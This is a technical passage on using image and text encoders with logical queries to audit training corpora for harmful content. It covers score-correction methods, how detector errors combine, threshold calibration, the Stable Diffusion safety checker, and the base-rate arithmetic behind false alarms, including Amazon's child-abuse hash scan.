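The exclusion has moved the patient on the ward from a tie for second place to first, and the man beside the car, the only image she wanted, down to third. Searching for "injury" alone would have worked better. With a threshold of 0.9, the query flags both hospital pictures and misses the man. If she deletes the flagged images, the image generator will train on the car crash but not on the surgical textbook.

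## Scoring concepts separately and applying the logic outside the encoder

If an encoder mishandles "and" and "not", an auditor can use it to score each concept separately and then apply the operators to the scores. In tests on everyday objects, this corrects most of the logical errors. The results then depend on how well the encoder detects each concept, and detection errors add up as the query gets longer.

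### From a sentence to a corrected score

Alshehri and colleagues call their method logic-constrained score editing (LCSE). A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, first splits the query into concepts, marks the excluded ones and names the operator. It works from 83 examples because "no" doesn't always mark an excluded concept. A search for "no smoking sign" should find signs, and a search for "no fewer than 3 dogs" should find dogs. For the query "an injury, not in a medical setting", the model should return "injury" as required, "medical setting" as excluded and "and" as the operator.

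The encoder then gives each image a cosine similarity s to each concept, and an S-shaped function called a sigmoid turns s into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-β(s - μ)))

μ is the similarity at which p equals 0.5, and β sets how steeply p rises around that point. For CLIP, Alshehri and colleagues use μ = 0.22 and β = 30, which they chose by trying out values on a separate set of COCO photographs. A similarity of 0.26 then gives p = 0.77, and 0.17 gives p = 0.18.

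For an excluded concept, 1 - p replaces p. If q₁ to qₘ are the numbers after this step, a power mean combines them:

M = ((q₁^γ + q₂^γ + … + qₘ^γ) / m)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1, M is the ordinary average. Lowering γ moves M towards the smallest of the numbers, and raising it moves M towards the largest. LCSE uses γ = 10 for "or" and γ = -1 for "and". For two concepts, the "and" score is 2q₁q₂ / (q₁ + q₂).

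The last step adjusts the whole-sentence score instead of replacing it:

corrected score = whole-sentence score + (logit(M) - logit(average of the p values)) / β

The logit of x, ln(x / (1 - x)), reverses the sigmoid, so the correction is on the same scale as the cosine similarities. The average of the p values is roughly what a system would compute if it pooled the evidence and ignored the operators. If the query has no operators, M equals that average and the score doesn't change.

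CLIP's similarities are much lower than those of the toy encoder in earlier sections, so this table uses invented scores in CLIP's range for the same four images.

| Image | Injury score | Medical-setting score | p for injury | 1 - p for medical setting | M | Whole-sentence score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man bleeding beside a wrecked car | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.278 |
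| Close-up of a surgical wound | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.223 |
| Patient with a head wound on a ward | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.189 |
| Empty operating theatre | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.158 |

For the picture of the man beside the car, the average of the two p values is 0.48. The logits of 0.79 and 0.48 are about 1.34 and -0.10, so the correction is 1.44 / 30 = 0.048. The whole-sentence score ranks this picture below both hospital pictures, but the corrected score ranks it first.

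The values of p are not calibrated probabilities. Alshehri and colleagues report that the best μ roughly matches the median similarity of images that contain the concept, so about half of those images get a p below 0.5. This matters little when the auditor only wants a ranking.

But accuracy depends heavily on μ. On questions about "not", it was 88.0% with μ = 0.22, 77.7% with 0.20 and 58.3% with 0.18. About 50 labelled images were enough to find the right value for CLIP. Those images showed everyday objects from COCO, so an auditor looking for gore would need labelled images of gore.

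Using a single μ for all images also causes false detections of excluded concepts because, as Kim and colleagues point out, some images have a high similarity to almost every concept. Their method therefore compares the scores for the excluded and wanted concepts in the same image. In the table, the surgical close-up scores 0.25 for "medical setting", which is above the 0.22 cut-off, so LCSE penalises it. It scores 0.30 for "injury", so Kim and colleagues' method treats the medical setting as almost absent. This protects images that score high on everything, but it lets through hospital pictures with a very prominent wound. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't remove all the false detections.

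### Results on everyday objects

To test the operators, Alshehri and colleagues built FACTOR-Bench. Each of its 1,100 main questions shows a COCO photograph with two captions, one true and one false, so guessing scores 50%. The captions are short and mostly differ in their logic, as in "car or bicycle" versus "car and bicycle". An object detector confirmed which objects were present. The table compares LCSE with plain CLIP and with NegationCLIP, the best of the retrained models on this test.

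| Query | CLIP | NegationCLIP | LCSE with CLIP | LCSE with SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not A | 58.0% | 76.3% | 88.0% | 92.7% |
| A and B | 68.7% | 91.3% | 84.7% | 89.3% |
| A or B | 42.0% | 62.7% | 90.7% | 98.7% |
| A and not B | 66.0% | 79.2% | 82.8% | 86.4% |
| Neither A nor B | 54.4% | 58.8% | 82.4% | 88.8% |
| All questions | 58.3% | 73.2% | 85.5% | 90.7% |

SigLIP 2 on its own scored 65.0%, so most of the last column's advantage over plain CLIP comes from the method, not the newer encoder. For "A and not B", the form of the auditor's query, LCSE with CLIP is only 3.6 points ahead of NegationCLIP. But on the polarity test, ranking by 1 - p gives an AUC of 88.7%, compared with only 19.0% for NegationCLIP.

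LCSE does worse on questions with concepts that the encoder detects poorly. Alshehri and colleagues sorted the questions by the AUC of the worst-detected concept in each.

| AUC of the worst-detected concept | Questions | CLIP | LCSE with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | 417 | 57.8% | 90.4% |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | 479 | 61.4% | 85.2% |
| Below 0.75 | 204 | 52.0% | 76.0% |

More than 60% of the questions fall in the lower two rows, even though they are about objects like cars and dogs. "Injury" and "medical setting" are vaguer than any of these objects, and the experiment doesn't show which row they would fall in.

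The method also handles longer formulas by evaluating the innermost brackets first. On nested queries with three concepts, such as "(A and B) or C" against "(A or B) and C", LCSE scored 80.5% and plain CLIP 51.0%. LCSE scored 95.2% on unnested queries with three or four concepts, but the false captions in that test had at least two wrong concepts, which made them easier to reject.

Most of this evidence concerns one or two concepts at a time, drawn from 79 kinds of everyday object. Alshehri and colleagues leave relations and counting to future work. Harm often depends on relations. For example, "person and knife and injury" matches both a stabbing and a cook who has cut his thumb.

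### Whether to keep the whole-sentence score

An auditor could leave out the whole-sentence score and rank images by M alone. This raised accuracy on FACTOR-Bench from 85.5% to 89.4%. But it lowered the share of correct photographs among the first five results from 50.8% to 34.5% in NegBench's retrieval test, whose captions describe whole scenes. Plain CLIP reached 48.0%. Scoring the concepts separately loses information about the scene that the full sentence contains.

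Keeping the whole-sentence score also keeps its inconsistencies. Alshehri and colleagues compared logically equivalent queries, such as "neither A nor B" and "not A and not B". LCSE's scores for these queries differed by more than 0.001 in 90% of cases, the same rate as CLIP's. Scores from M alone never differed by that much, because equivalent queries lead to the same calculation. An auditor who splits a query between reviewers and adds up their counts should therefore use only the concept scores, while one who is looking for a particular kind of scene has reason to use the whole-sentence score as well.

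The auditor can also write the formula by hand instead of having a language model parse the query. Using the model's parses lowers accuracy only slightly (85.2%, compared with 85.5% for perfect parses), but when the model misses an operator, the auditor gets the encoder's uncorrected reading of "not" without knowing it.

### Scoring concepts together as well as apart

Vexler and colleagues found that simple ways of scoring concepts separately can give worse results than ignoring the logic. They used QUEST, a set of logical queries over 325,000 Wikipedia articles, and reranked the first 1,000 results of a whole-sentence search in several ways. The figures are mean average precision over six types of query.

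| Method | BGE-Large | E5-base | E5-base retrained on logical queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-sentence scoring | 0.065 | 0.069 | 0.119 |
| Min and max | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.098 |
| Product | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.106 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.111 |
| Vexler and colleagues' operators | 0.079 | 0.084 | 0.141 |

One problem with the min and max rule is that raw similarities for different concepts are on different scales. If every article scores between 0.5 and 0.6 for one concept and between 0.7 and 0.9 for another, an "and" query always takes the first score, and the second concept has no influence. But rescaling each concept's scores to the same range barely improved the rule. The parts of a query carry less information than the whole, which causes LCSE's trouble without the whole-sentence score and probably explains the rest of the gap here.

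Vexler and colleagues' operators, which they call neuro-symbolic fuzzy logic (NSFL), therefore also use the encoder's score for the concepts together. The idea is to measure how much an item's score changes when a concept joins the query. For "A and not B", the basic rule is

score(A) - g × (score(A and B) - score(A))

Here g is the item's score for B divided by the highest score for B among the candidates. For the photograph of a man with a dog from the previous section, adding "giraffe" to the query lowers the score from 0.35 to 0.27, which suggests the photograph contains no giraffe. The photograph scores 0.20 for "giraffe" alone. If the best giraffe picture among the candidates scores 0.40, g is 0.5, and the photograph's score for "dog but not giraffe" rises to 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.39. If a picture did contain a giraffe, adding "giraffe" to the query should raise its score, and the rule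 would then lower its score for "dog but not giraffe".

For "A and B", the rule doubles the joint score and subtracts the larger of the two separate scores. The same photograph scores 0.44 for "dog and man" and 0.27 for "dog and giraffe", and the rule widens the gap by changing these scores to 0.53 and 0.19. For "or", the rule takes the highest score available. In extreme cases, each rule instead uses the encoder's own joint or whole-sentence score.

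These rules account for the rise from 25.6% to 50.8% on NevIR reported in the previous section, which still leaves about half of the pairs wrong. The rule used there doubles the score for the negated query and subtracts the score for the same query without the negation. It works because "not" shifts the encoder's scores slightly in the right direction.

On QUEST, mean average precision for "A and not B" with BGE-Large rose 50%, from 0.050 to 0.075, which is still very low. Recall is easier to interpret for an audit. With the encoder retrained on logical queries, the first 100 results contained 39.7% of the right articles for "A and not B" before the correction and 42.3% after it, so an auditor who read all 100 would still miss more than half of the right articles.

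The rules don't always beat simpler methods either. On "A and not B" queries over COCO photographs, NSFL raised the mean average precision of the BLIP image encoder from 0.323 to 0.514, but plain projection reached 0.639. This is probably because most COCO photographs of one object lack the other, so it is enough to stop B from raising the score. NSFL did better on "A and B" queries, scoring 0.179 compared with 0.049 for adding the two concept vectors. With SigLIP, however, NSFL was slightly worse on "A and B" than whole-sentence scoring.

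Vexler and colleagues describe their operators as "engineering realizations rather than a closed algebra". In a closed algebra, combining two scores would give another score of the same kind, which the next operator could take as input. Their operators can produce values below 0 or above 1, and applying the two-concept "and" twice to get a three-concept "and" makes results worse, so they had to write a separate rule for it. Their method covers a fixed list of query forms, so an auditor who wants "(gore or torture) and not (film or game)" would have to devise a new rule or use a method that supports nested queries, such as LCSE.

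Vexler and colleagues also warn that excluding a concept may suppress a group of people whom the encoder wrongly associates with it. Similarly, if the encoder associates toys with children, the query "weapon and not toy" will lower the scores of pictures of children with real guns, the pictures the auditor would most want to see.

### Features of a language model as concept scores

For text, concept scores can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates a language model's internal state into a long list of numbers, called features, from which it can rebuild the original state. Because only a few features can be nonzero at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs. Jiang and colleagues ran texts through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and used the company Goodfire's autoencoder, which has 65,536 features. A text's score for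 each feature is the feature's highest value at any word or part of a word.

Features handle "not" better than embeddings do, because a feature is 0 when it doesn't detect its concept, whereas an image that lacks a concept still has some cosine similarity to it. Features can also capture what a text is like, not only what it is about. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text that discussed such loops, while features returned a text that repeated the same French phrase over and over. An auditor needs this distinction to find threats rather than news reports about threats.

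Jiang and colleagues tested retrieval on six collections of 10,000 texts each, with 30 to 50 queries per collection about properties such as tone or style of reasoning. A language model judged which texts were relevant. The features matched or beat the other methods in most comparisons, and did best on chat responses, reasoning traces and general web text, which resemble the autoencoder's training data. Combining the features with the best ordinary embedding method worked better than either alone.

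This retrieval method scores each text by a weighted sum of the relevant features, so a strong feature can make up for a missing one, as in CLIP. An auditor who wants a strict "and" would have to apply it to the features herself. The score is also a maximum over the whole text, so a novel with a child in the first chapter and a knife in the twentieth would match "child and knife".

Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features. They suggest that the rest are missing because Goodfire had removed "a significant portion of harmful features", which are the ones an auditor most needs. Some relevant features remained, since those for offensive language appeared with those for race, gender and religion in a collection of internet comments. But a search for a removed feature returns the nearest ones still on the list, and the results look like those of any other search.

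Even with a complete list, a query could give wrong results. Jiang and colleagues mention a known weakness called feature absorption, in which a specific feature responds in place of a general one that should also respond. The "weapon" feature might stay at zero for a text about pistols because a "pistol" feature responds instead, and the text would then pass the test for "not weapon".

On the other hand, features can reveal patterns that nobody thought to search for. In 10,000 examples of the data used to fine-tune the language model Tulu 3, Jiang and colleagues found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for hope in the answers. Many of the answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The trained model had learned to use the phrase, even on some programming questions when they had several parts and included a character.

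### How errors combine

Whatever the source of the scores, a threshold turns each one into a detector that answers yes or no. Medical statisticians have studied how to combine such answers, because doctors often base a diagnosis on several tests. They call recall "sensitivity". Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the basic rules for tests whose errors are independent. If two detectors have recalls r₁ and r₂, then

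recall of "A and B" = r₁ × r₂

recall of "A or B" = 1 - (1 - r₁)(1 - r₂)

The second formula assumes that both detectors could find the item, as two tests for one disease can. Two detectors with 90% recall each find 81% of the matches under "and", and 99% under "or". With five required concepts, "and" finds 59%, and with ten, 35%. When an auditor adds conditions to make her query more precise, she loses true matches with each one, even if every detector is good. She can recover some by using "or" to join several descriptions of one concept, such as "wound", "bleeding" and "injury", but this also produces more false alarms.

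Exclusions lose true finds in a different way. An item passes "not medical setting" if the medical detector stays silent, so what matters is how often that detector gives a false alarm. Suppose the injury detector recognises 90% of injuries and wrongly flags 5% of other images, and the medical detector recognises 90% of medical settings and wrongly flags 10% of other images. If their errors are independent, the query "injury and not medical setting" flags these shares of each kind of image:

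| What the image shows | Calculation | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Injury, no medical setting | 0.90 × 0.90 | 81% |
| Injury in a medical setting | 0.90 × 0.10 | 9% |
| No injury, no medical setting | 0.05 × 0.90 | 4.5% |
| No injury, medical setting | 0.05 × 0.10 | 0.5% |

In nearly half of the 19% of true matches that the query misses, the injury detector was correct but the medical detector falsely detected a medical setting. Combining the scores before applying a threshold doesn't prevent this. Suppose an ambulance in the background raises the medical-setting score for the image of the man beside the car from 0.17 to 0.25. If the image's whole-sentence score stays the same, LCSE lowers its corrected score from 0.278 to 0.184, and it drops from first place to below both hospital pictures. A wrongly excluded image is harder for the auditor to catch than a false alarm, because it doesn't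 appear on her list.

Errors are rarely independent, least of all when one encoder supplies all the scores. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which evaluates tests for a gut infection in sheep, gives the formulas for dependent tests:

recall of "A and B" = r₁r₂ + c

recall of "A or B" = 1 - ((1 - r₁)(1 - r₂) + c)

The covariance c is positive if the detectors tend to miss the same items and negative if they tend to miss different ones. A positive c raises the recall of "and" and lowers that of "or". If both detectors have 90% recall, "and" can find between 80% and 90% of the matches and "or" between 90% and 100%, so the 81% expected for "and" under independence is close to the worst case. The range is much wider for weaker detectors. If both have 50% recall, "and" finds 25% of the matches when the errors are independent, but it could find anything from 0%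 to 50%.

Böttcher and colleagues describe two coronavirus tests that fail on different cases. A PCR test detects the virus early in an infection, while antibodies may take weeks to appear, by which time the PCR test is often negative again. Requiring both tests to be positive would miss many patients. An auditor would make the same mistake by searching for injuries with "blood and bandage", since fresh wounds often have no bandage, and a bandage often hides the blood.

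For "A and not B", the effect of a positive covariance is reversed. Write r for the recall of the injury detector and f for the false-alarm rate of the medical one. Among true finds, the query flags the share

r(1 - f) - c

where c is positive if the images that set off the injury detector also tend to set off the medical one. This is likely, because blood and bandages suggest both concepts, and because some images score high for everything. If r is 70% and f is 30%, independence gives 49%, but the true figure can be as low as 40%. The losses would also fall on the most obvious injuries.

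Correlation between the detectors' errors matters most for false alarms. If two detectors each wrongly flag 5% of the images that contain neither concept, combining them with "and" flags 0.25% of those images when the errors are independent, but 5% when both detectors make the same mistakes. An auditor who searches for "gore and blood" to get fewer false alarms may gain very little, because a photo of spaghetti in tomato sauce could fool both detectors.

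Testing each detector separately doesn't reveal the covariance. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, note that the covariance is hard to estimate when each test was evaluated in a different study. In an audit, good recall for "injury" and for "medical setting" therefore doesn't determine the recall of the combined query. To estimate that, someone has to label a sample of images for both concepts and run both detectors on it.

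Fanshawe and colleagues also describe what happens when only patients who test positive on a first test get a second one. Patients the first test misses never get the second, however good it is. NSFL works this way when it reranks the first 1,000 results of a whole-sentence search, and so does an auditor who fetches a list of candidates for "injury" and filters it. If the first search finds 60% of the true matches and the filter keeps 81% of those, she ends up with 49% of the true matches. Scanning the full corpus avoids the loss from the first search.

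## Thresholds, and what rarity does to them

To count or delete images, an auditor has to cut off the ranking at a threshold. The same score can mean different things for different concepts, so a threshold that works for one may fail for another. If the harmful content is rare enough, most of the images above even a well-chosen threshold will be harmless.

### Why a similarity of 0.25 is not a probability

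CLIP's training only compares scores with one another. For each caption in a batch, it turns the scores s₁ to sₙ of the images into shares that add up to 1:

share of image i = e^(sᵢ/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + … + e^(sₙ/T))

Training pushes the right image's share towards 1 for each caption, and the right caption's share towards 1 for each image. T sets how much small differences in score count. If every score rose by 0.1, the top and bottom of the fraction would both grow by a factor of e^(0.1/T), so the shares would stay the same. The procedure therefore doesn't tie a score of 0.25 to a 25% chance of a match, or to any other particular chance. *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can rank examples correctly and still produce poorly calibrated scores. Its remedy is to fit a simple curve to human judgements.

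A second problem is that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors form two separate clouds, each with its own centre away from the origin. *Hide and Seek* (2026) models a text vector, before CLIP rescales it to length 1, as the centre of the text cloud plus a part specific to the concept, and treats image vectors the same way. Write m and n for the centres of the text and image clouds, c for the concept's own part and x for the image's own part. The score is then

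(m + c)·(n + x) = m·n + m·x + c·n + c·x

Only the last term measures how well the image matches the concept. The first is the same for every pair. The second depends only on the image, which helps explain why some images score high for almost every concept. The third depends only on the concept and raises or lowers that concept's scores equally for all images. These invented numbers show how the third term affects a shared threshold.

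| Concept | Offset from the first and third terms | Score of a matching image | Score of a non-matching image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wound | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Torture | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Each concept perfectly separates its own images from the rest, but no single threshold works for both concepts. At 0.22, the wound is detected but the torture is missed. At 0.17, both are detected, but all the other images are also flagged as wounds.

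*Hide and Seek* subtracts the centre of the text cloud, which removes the first two terms. The concept's offset remains, but it does no harm when the aim is to find the best images for one concept. An auditor comparing concepts would have to subtract the image centre as well. A different correction, sliding the two clouds together, can create new offsets. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) show in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* that it changes each concept's score by a different amount. They used CLIP to classify the images in ten collections while moving the clouds closer. Accuracy improved at first, then fell as CLIP put more and more images into a few classes.

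Sato and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary hubness, in which a few points are among the nearest neighbours of many others. The images that score high for almost everything are an example of such points.

Thresholds do not carry over from text queries to image queries either. According to *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026), two images tend to be more similar than an image and a text because there is a gap between the image and text embeddings. An auditor who replaces the phrase "an injury" with an example photograph therefore needs a new threshold.

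SigLIP's training treats each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question, and its output looks like a probability, but it isn't the probability that an image in the auditor's corpus shows a wound. Even a perfectly calibrated SigLIP would give the probability that a caption belongs to an image in a training batch, where nearly all pairs are mismatches by design. *Language as a Label* (2025), a small study of everyday postures, found that adjusting T brought the confidence of CLIP-type models closer to their accuracy but worked less well for SigLIP. That test made the model choose among a few classes, which suits CLIP's training better, so it doesn't settle how well SigLIP can be calibrated on yes-or-no questions.

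### One threshold for every query

Weller and colleagues, whose theorem limits how many result sets a query vector can return, also define two ranks for a record of which items match each query. The "globally thresholdable rank" is the smallest number of coordinates with which some set of vectors could score every match above a single threshold, shared by all queries, and every non-match below it. The "row-wise thresholdable rank" is the smallest number that suffices when each query may have its own threshold.

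Weller and colleagues prove that using one threshold for all queries requires at most one more embedding dimension than using a separate threshold for each. If query i needs the threshold τᵢ, add a coordinate of -τᵢ to its vector and a coordinate of 1 to every item. Each score for that query then falls by τᵢ, and 0 works as the threshold for all queries. The proof makes lenient assumptions, since it allows vectors of any length and a gap of any size between matches and non-matches. Encoders lack a shared threshold because their training doesn't require one, and an auditor can compensate by setting a threshold for each concept.

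### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

A widely used filter already works this way. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, comes with a safety checker that blacks out pictures it judges explicit, and Hugging Face (2023) publishes the code. The checker computes the CLIP embedding of a picture and compares it with 17 stored concept vectors, each with its own threshold. Three further "special care" concepts also have thresholds, but they can't flag a picture by themselves. The rule has two steps:

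1. If the picture's cosine with any special-care concept exceeds that concept's threshold, set δ to 0.01. Otherwise, set δ to 0.
2. Flag the picture if, for at least one of the 17 concepts, its cosine exceeds the concept's threshold minus δ.

Suppose one concept has a threshold of 0.20 and a picture scores 0.195 for it. The picture passes unless it also matches a special-care concept, which lowers the threshold to 0.19 and causes the checker to flag it. In Boolean terms, the checker flags a picture if it has a strong match for any of the 17 concepts, or a special-care match and a slightly weaker match for any of the 17. The formula has no "not", so it avoids the failures of negation, but it also can't exempt a medical picture. The programmers included a setting that lowers all the thresholds at once, and commented that a stricter filter may catch more benign images.

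Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, ran the checker on 11,685 photographs without people, which they treated as safe. It flagged 131, or 1.1%, partly because the "or" in its rule means that a match on any of the 17 concepts flags a picture. If no picture matched more than one concept, an average false-alarm rate of 0.066% per concept would produce the 1.1% total.

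The false-alarm rate also depends on the corpus, so a rate measured on one collection can be badly wrong for another. Leu and colleagues found a similar rate for the checker on COCO's everyday photographs, but a substantially higher one on images Google had collected from the web with fewer restrictions. The difference was greatest for another filter, a small network trained on CLIP embeddings, which flagged one of the 11,685 pictures without people but 7.5% of the web images, over 800 times the rate. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) reports that three classifiers wrongly flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of contemporary works that had been censored, and between 7.4% and 35.8% of a more general art collection. The study counted all artistic nudity as safe, which not every auditor would.

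How much the checker misses depends on what counts as unsafe. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project in which people tried to get image generators to produce harmful pictures, found that the checker flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked unsafe. Those images included violence and stereotypes, whereas the checker mainly targets sexual content. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on sexual content alone and reported F1 scores of 0.83 for real photographs and 0.73 for AI-generated pictures. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The thresholds evidently suit some kinds of image better than others, even for the concepts that the checker covers.

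### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose a corpus has 5 billion items and one in a million, or 5,000 in total, is harmful. An auditor runs a query that has 95% recall and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless items, a far lower rate than the safety checker's. The query finds 4,750 harmful items, but it also flags about 5 million harmless ones. Only about one in 1,050 flagged items is harmful.

The same query would work very well for a more common harm.

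| Share of items that are harmful | Harmful items | True finds | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 million | 47.5 million | 4.95 million | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500,000 | 475,000 | 5 million | 8.7% |
| 1 in a million | 5,000 | 4,750 | 5 million | 0.09% |

With r for recall, f for the false-alarm rate and π for prevalence, the formula behind the table is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 - π))

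For more than half of the flags to be correct, f must be smaller than about r × π. At a prevalence of one in a million, that means fewer than one false alarm per million harmless items.

A flag is strong evidence that an item is harmful. It multiplies the odds of harm (the number of harmful items divided by the number of harmless ones) by r/f, which is 950 here. But because the odds start at one in a million, a flag raises them only to about one in a thousand.

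Probabilities calibrated on a test set are also too high for a corpus where harmful images are rarer. If half the test images are harmful, a score that means a 90% probability of harm multiplies the odds by 9. In the corpus, where one image in a million is harmful, the same score means a probability of about 9 in a million. Researchers usually need test sets rich in harmful images, because a random sample would contain almost none. Qu and colleagues searched LAION-5B for unsafe keywords, and 36% of the photographs they could classify were unsafe. Precision on such a set is much higher than it would be on the whole corpus.

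### What a higher threshold costs

The obvious response is to raise the threshold. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* shows the trade-off for a retrained model related to CLIP on 442 images, 237 of them safe. The model's threshold applies to the length of the image vector instead of a cosine, but the trade-off is the same.

| Threshold | Safe images wrongly flagged | Unsafe images missed |
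|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 53.6% | 0% |
| 0.52 | 43.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.53 | 16.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.54 | 3.6% | 23.1% |
| 0.55 | 2.0% | 38.4% |

A change of 0.04 in the threshold turns a filter that flags half of the safe images into one that misses more than a third of the unsafe ones. Even the false-alarm rate in the last row is 20 times that of the query in the rarity example. A test with 237 safe images couldn't confirm a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, because at that rate it would most likely produce no false alarms.

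Detecting a rare harm requires a low false-positive rate, and this example shows how much recall a detector loses to reach it. Suppose the scores of harmless images are normally distributed around 0.15 and those of harmful images around 0.26, both with a standard deviation of 0.03. The detector is excellent, with an AUC of 99.5%. These are its results on the corpus of 5 billion images.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Recall | True finds | False alarms |
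|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.243 | 0.1% | 72% | about 3,600 | 5 million |
| 0.293 | 1 in a million | 14% | about 690 | 5,000 |

Even at a threshold that misses 86% of the harmful images, seven out of eight images on the auditor's list are false alarms. Results with real scores may be worse, because hubs can give harmless images high scores more often than a bell curve predicts.

The threshold is also hardest to set for the gravest harm, child abuse images. An auditor would normally test several values on labelled examples, but most people are not allowed to view or own these images. Qu and colleagues made sure their test set contained none.

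### Amazon's scan for child abuse images

In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of images and videos from the public web before training its AI models on them. It flagged 1,098,047 as possible child abuse material, removed them and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives such reports. After people reviewed the flagged items, Amazon confirmed 4,376, put the share of false positives at 99.60%, and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

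Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the scan compared hashes, or digital fingerprints, with those of known abuse images. This differs from a concept query, but it can tolerate small differences between fingerprints, so it also has a threshold. Amazon had set the threshold broadly to avoid missing anything, and a spokesperson called it "over-inclusive". The 99.60% therefore partly reflects that choice, and doesn't show how precise hash matching can be. Amazon reports that it changed the system in 2026 to reduce the rate substantially.

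The arithmetic is the same for any detector, including a concept query. Amazon gives no exact size for the scan, but if it covered 5 billion items, it wrongly flagged only about 0.02% of the harmless ones. A detector can correctly pass 99.98% of harmless items even when 99.6% of the items it flags are harmless.

The rate for hash matching doesn't apply to concept queries, because the two methods make different errors. Hash matching finds copies of images already on a list, so it misses new abuse images. A concept query could find new ones, but it has to distinguish them from a vast number of harmless pictures with similar content, so its false-alarm rate is likely to be higher than that of a careful hash comparison.

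The reports also misled people about what Amazon had found. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) made the source of the reports public in January 2026. For half a year before that, according to Pfefferkorn, journalists and lawmakers had read 380,000 of them as a wave of AI-generated abuse images because Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI". None concerned an AI-generated image, and many did not concern abuse. Publishing the number of flags from an audit can mislead readers in the same way, because when a harm is rare, that number mostly measures the false-alarm rate.

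### How much "and" helps

Requiring two matches instead of one can greatly raise precision. Suppose the auditor has several concepts that all fit the harm she is looking for, each with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and that their misses are independent. The table shows the effect of joining the concepts with "and" if their false alarms are also independent, and if each added concept wrongly matches one in ten of the remaining false alarms.

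| Concepts joined by "and" | True finds | False alarms, independent | False alarms, one in ten repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,750 | 5 million | 5 million |
| 2 | 4,513 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 4,287 | 5 | 50,000 |

If the errors are independent, adding a second concept raises precision from 0.09% to 47% and loses only 237 true finds. This is a far better trade-off than raising the threshold in the bell-curve example. But if one in ten false alarms recurs with each added concept, precision is only 0.9% after the second concept and 8% after the third.

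Even very different detectors make some of the same mistakes. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images that both Q16, a classifier built on CLIP, and the language model GPT-4V had classified as safe. Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful images and GPT-4V missed 14.4%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would have missed the same 4.4% of hateful images, and 58 shared misses would imply about 1,300 hateful images. That would be a third of all the unsafe images in the test set, which seems too many for one of 11 categories of harm. The shared misses make it risky to assume that two detectors err independently, though they don't show how much precision "and" would lose, because that depends on shared false alarms.

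The gain is also smaller when the concepts are common on their own. For the query "child and gun", if 5,000 images show both and 50 million images (1% of the corpus) show a child, the child detector correctly recognises 47.5 million of those 50 million. The gun detector then wrongly flags 0.1% of them, which adds about 47,500 false alarms to the 5,000 from images with neither. Precision falls from 47% to about 8%, although the detectors are as good as before and their errors are still independent. An auditor can expect most false alarms to show one concept but not the other, and their number depends largely on the false-positive rate of the detector for the rarer concept.

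### Whether a flag need only start a review

A defender of such queries can answer that a flag need not be the final decision. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), for example, found the safety checker's false-positive rate too high for its image-editing experiments but considers the checker suitable for warning users. Search systems that rerank candidates work similarly, and Weller and colleagues recommend using embeddings only to pick the candidates.

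In the rarity example, the query reduces the number of items to check from 5 billion to 5 million, which cuts the cost of checking a thousandfold. Qu and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and $20 to classify 1,000 images.

| Reviewer | All 5 billion items | The 5 million flags |
|---|---|---|
| A person, at 10 seconds per item | 13.9 million hours | 13,900 hours |
| GPT-4V, at the 2024 price | $100 million | $100,000 |

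One person would need about eight working years to review the flags. A company that trains large models could afford the $100,000, but most outside auditors could not. Qu and colleagues also found that GPT-4V's answers depended on how the question was worded, so they asked three times and took the majority answer, which costs more.

The second stage has to be accurate too. When detecting hateful images, GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe ones. At that rate, a reviewer would leave people 2.1 million false alarms to check. GPT-4V is an old model, and a reviewer that wrongly flagged 1% would leave only 50,000. A person could check those, along with the true finds, in about 150 hours. These estimates again assume that the reviewer isn't misled by the same features as the query.

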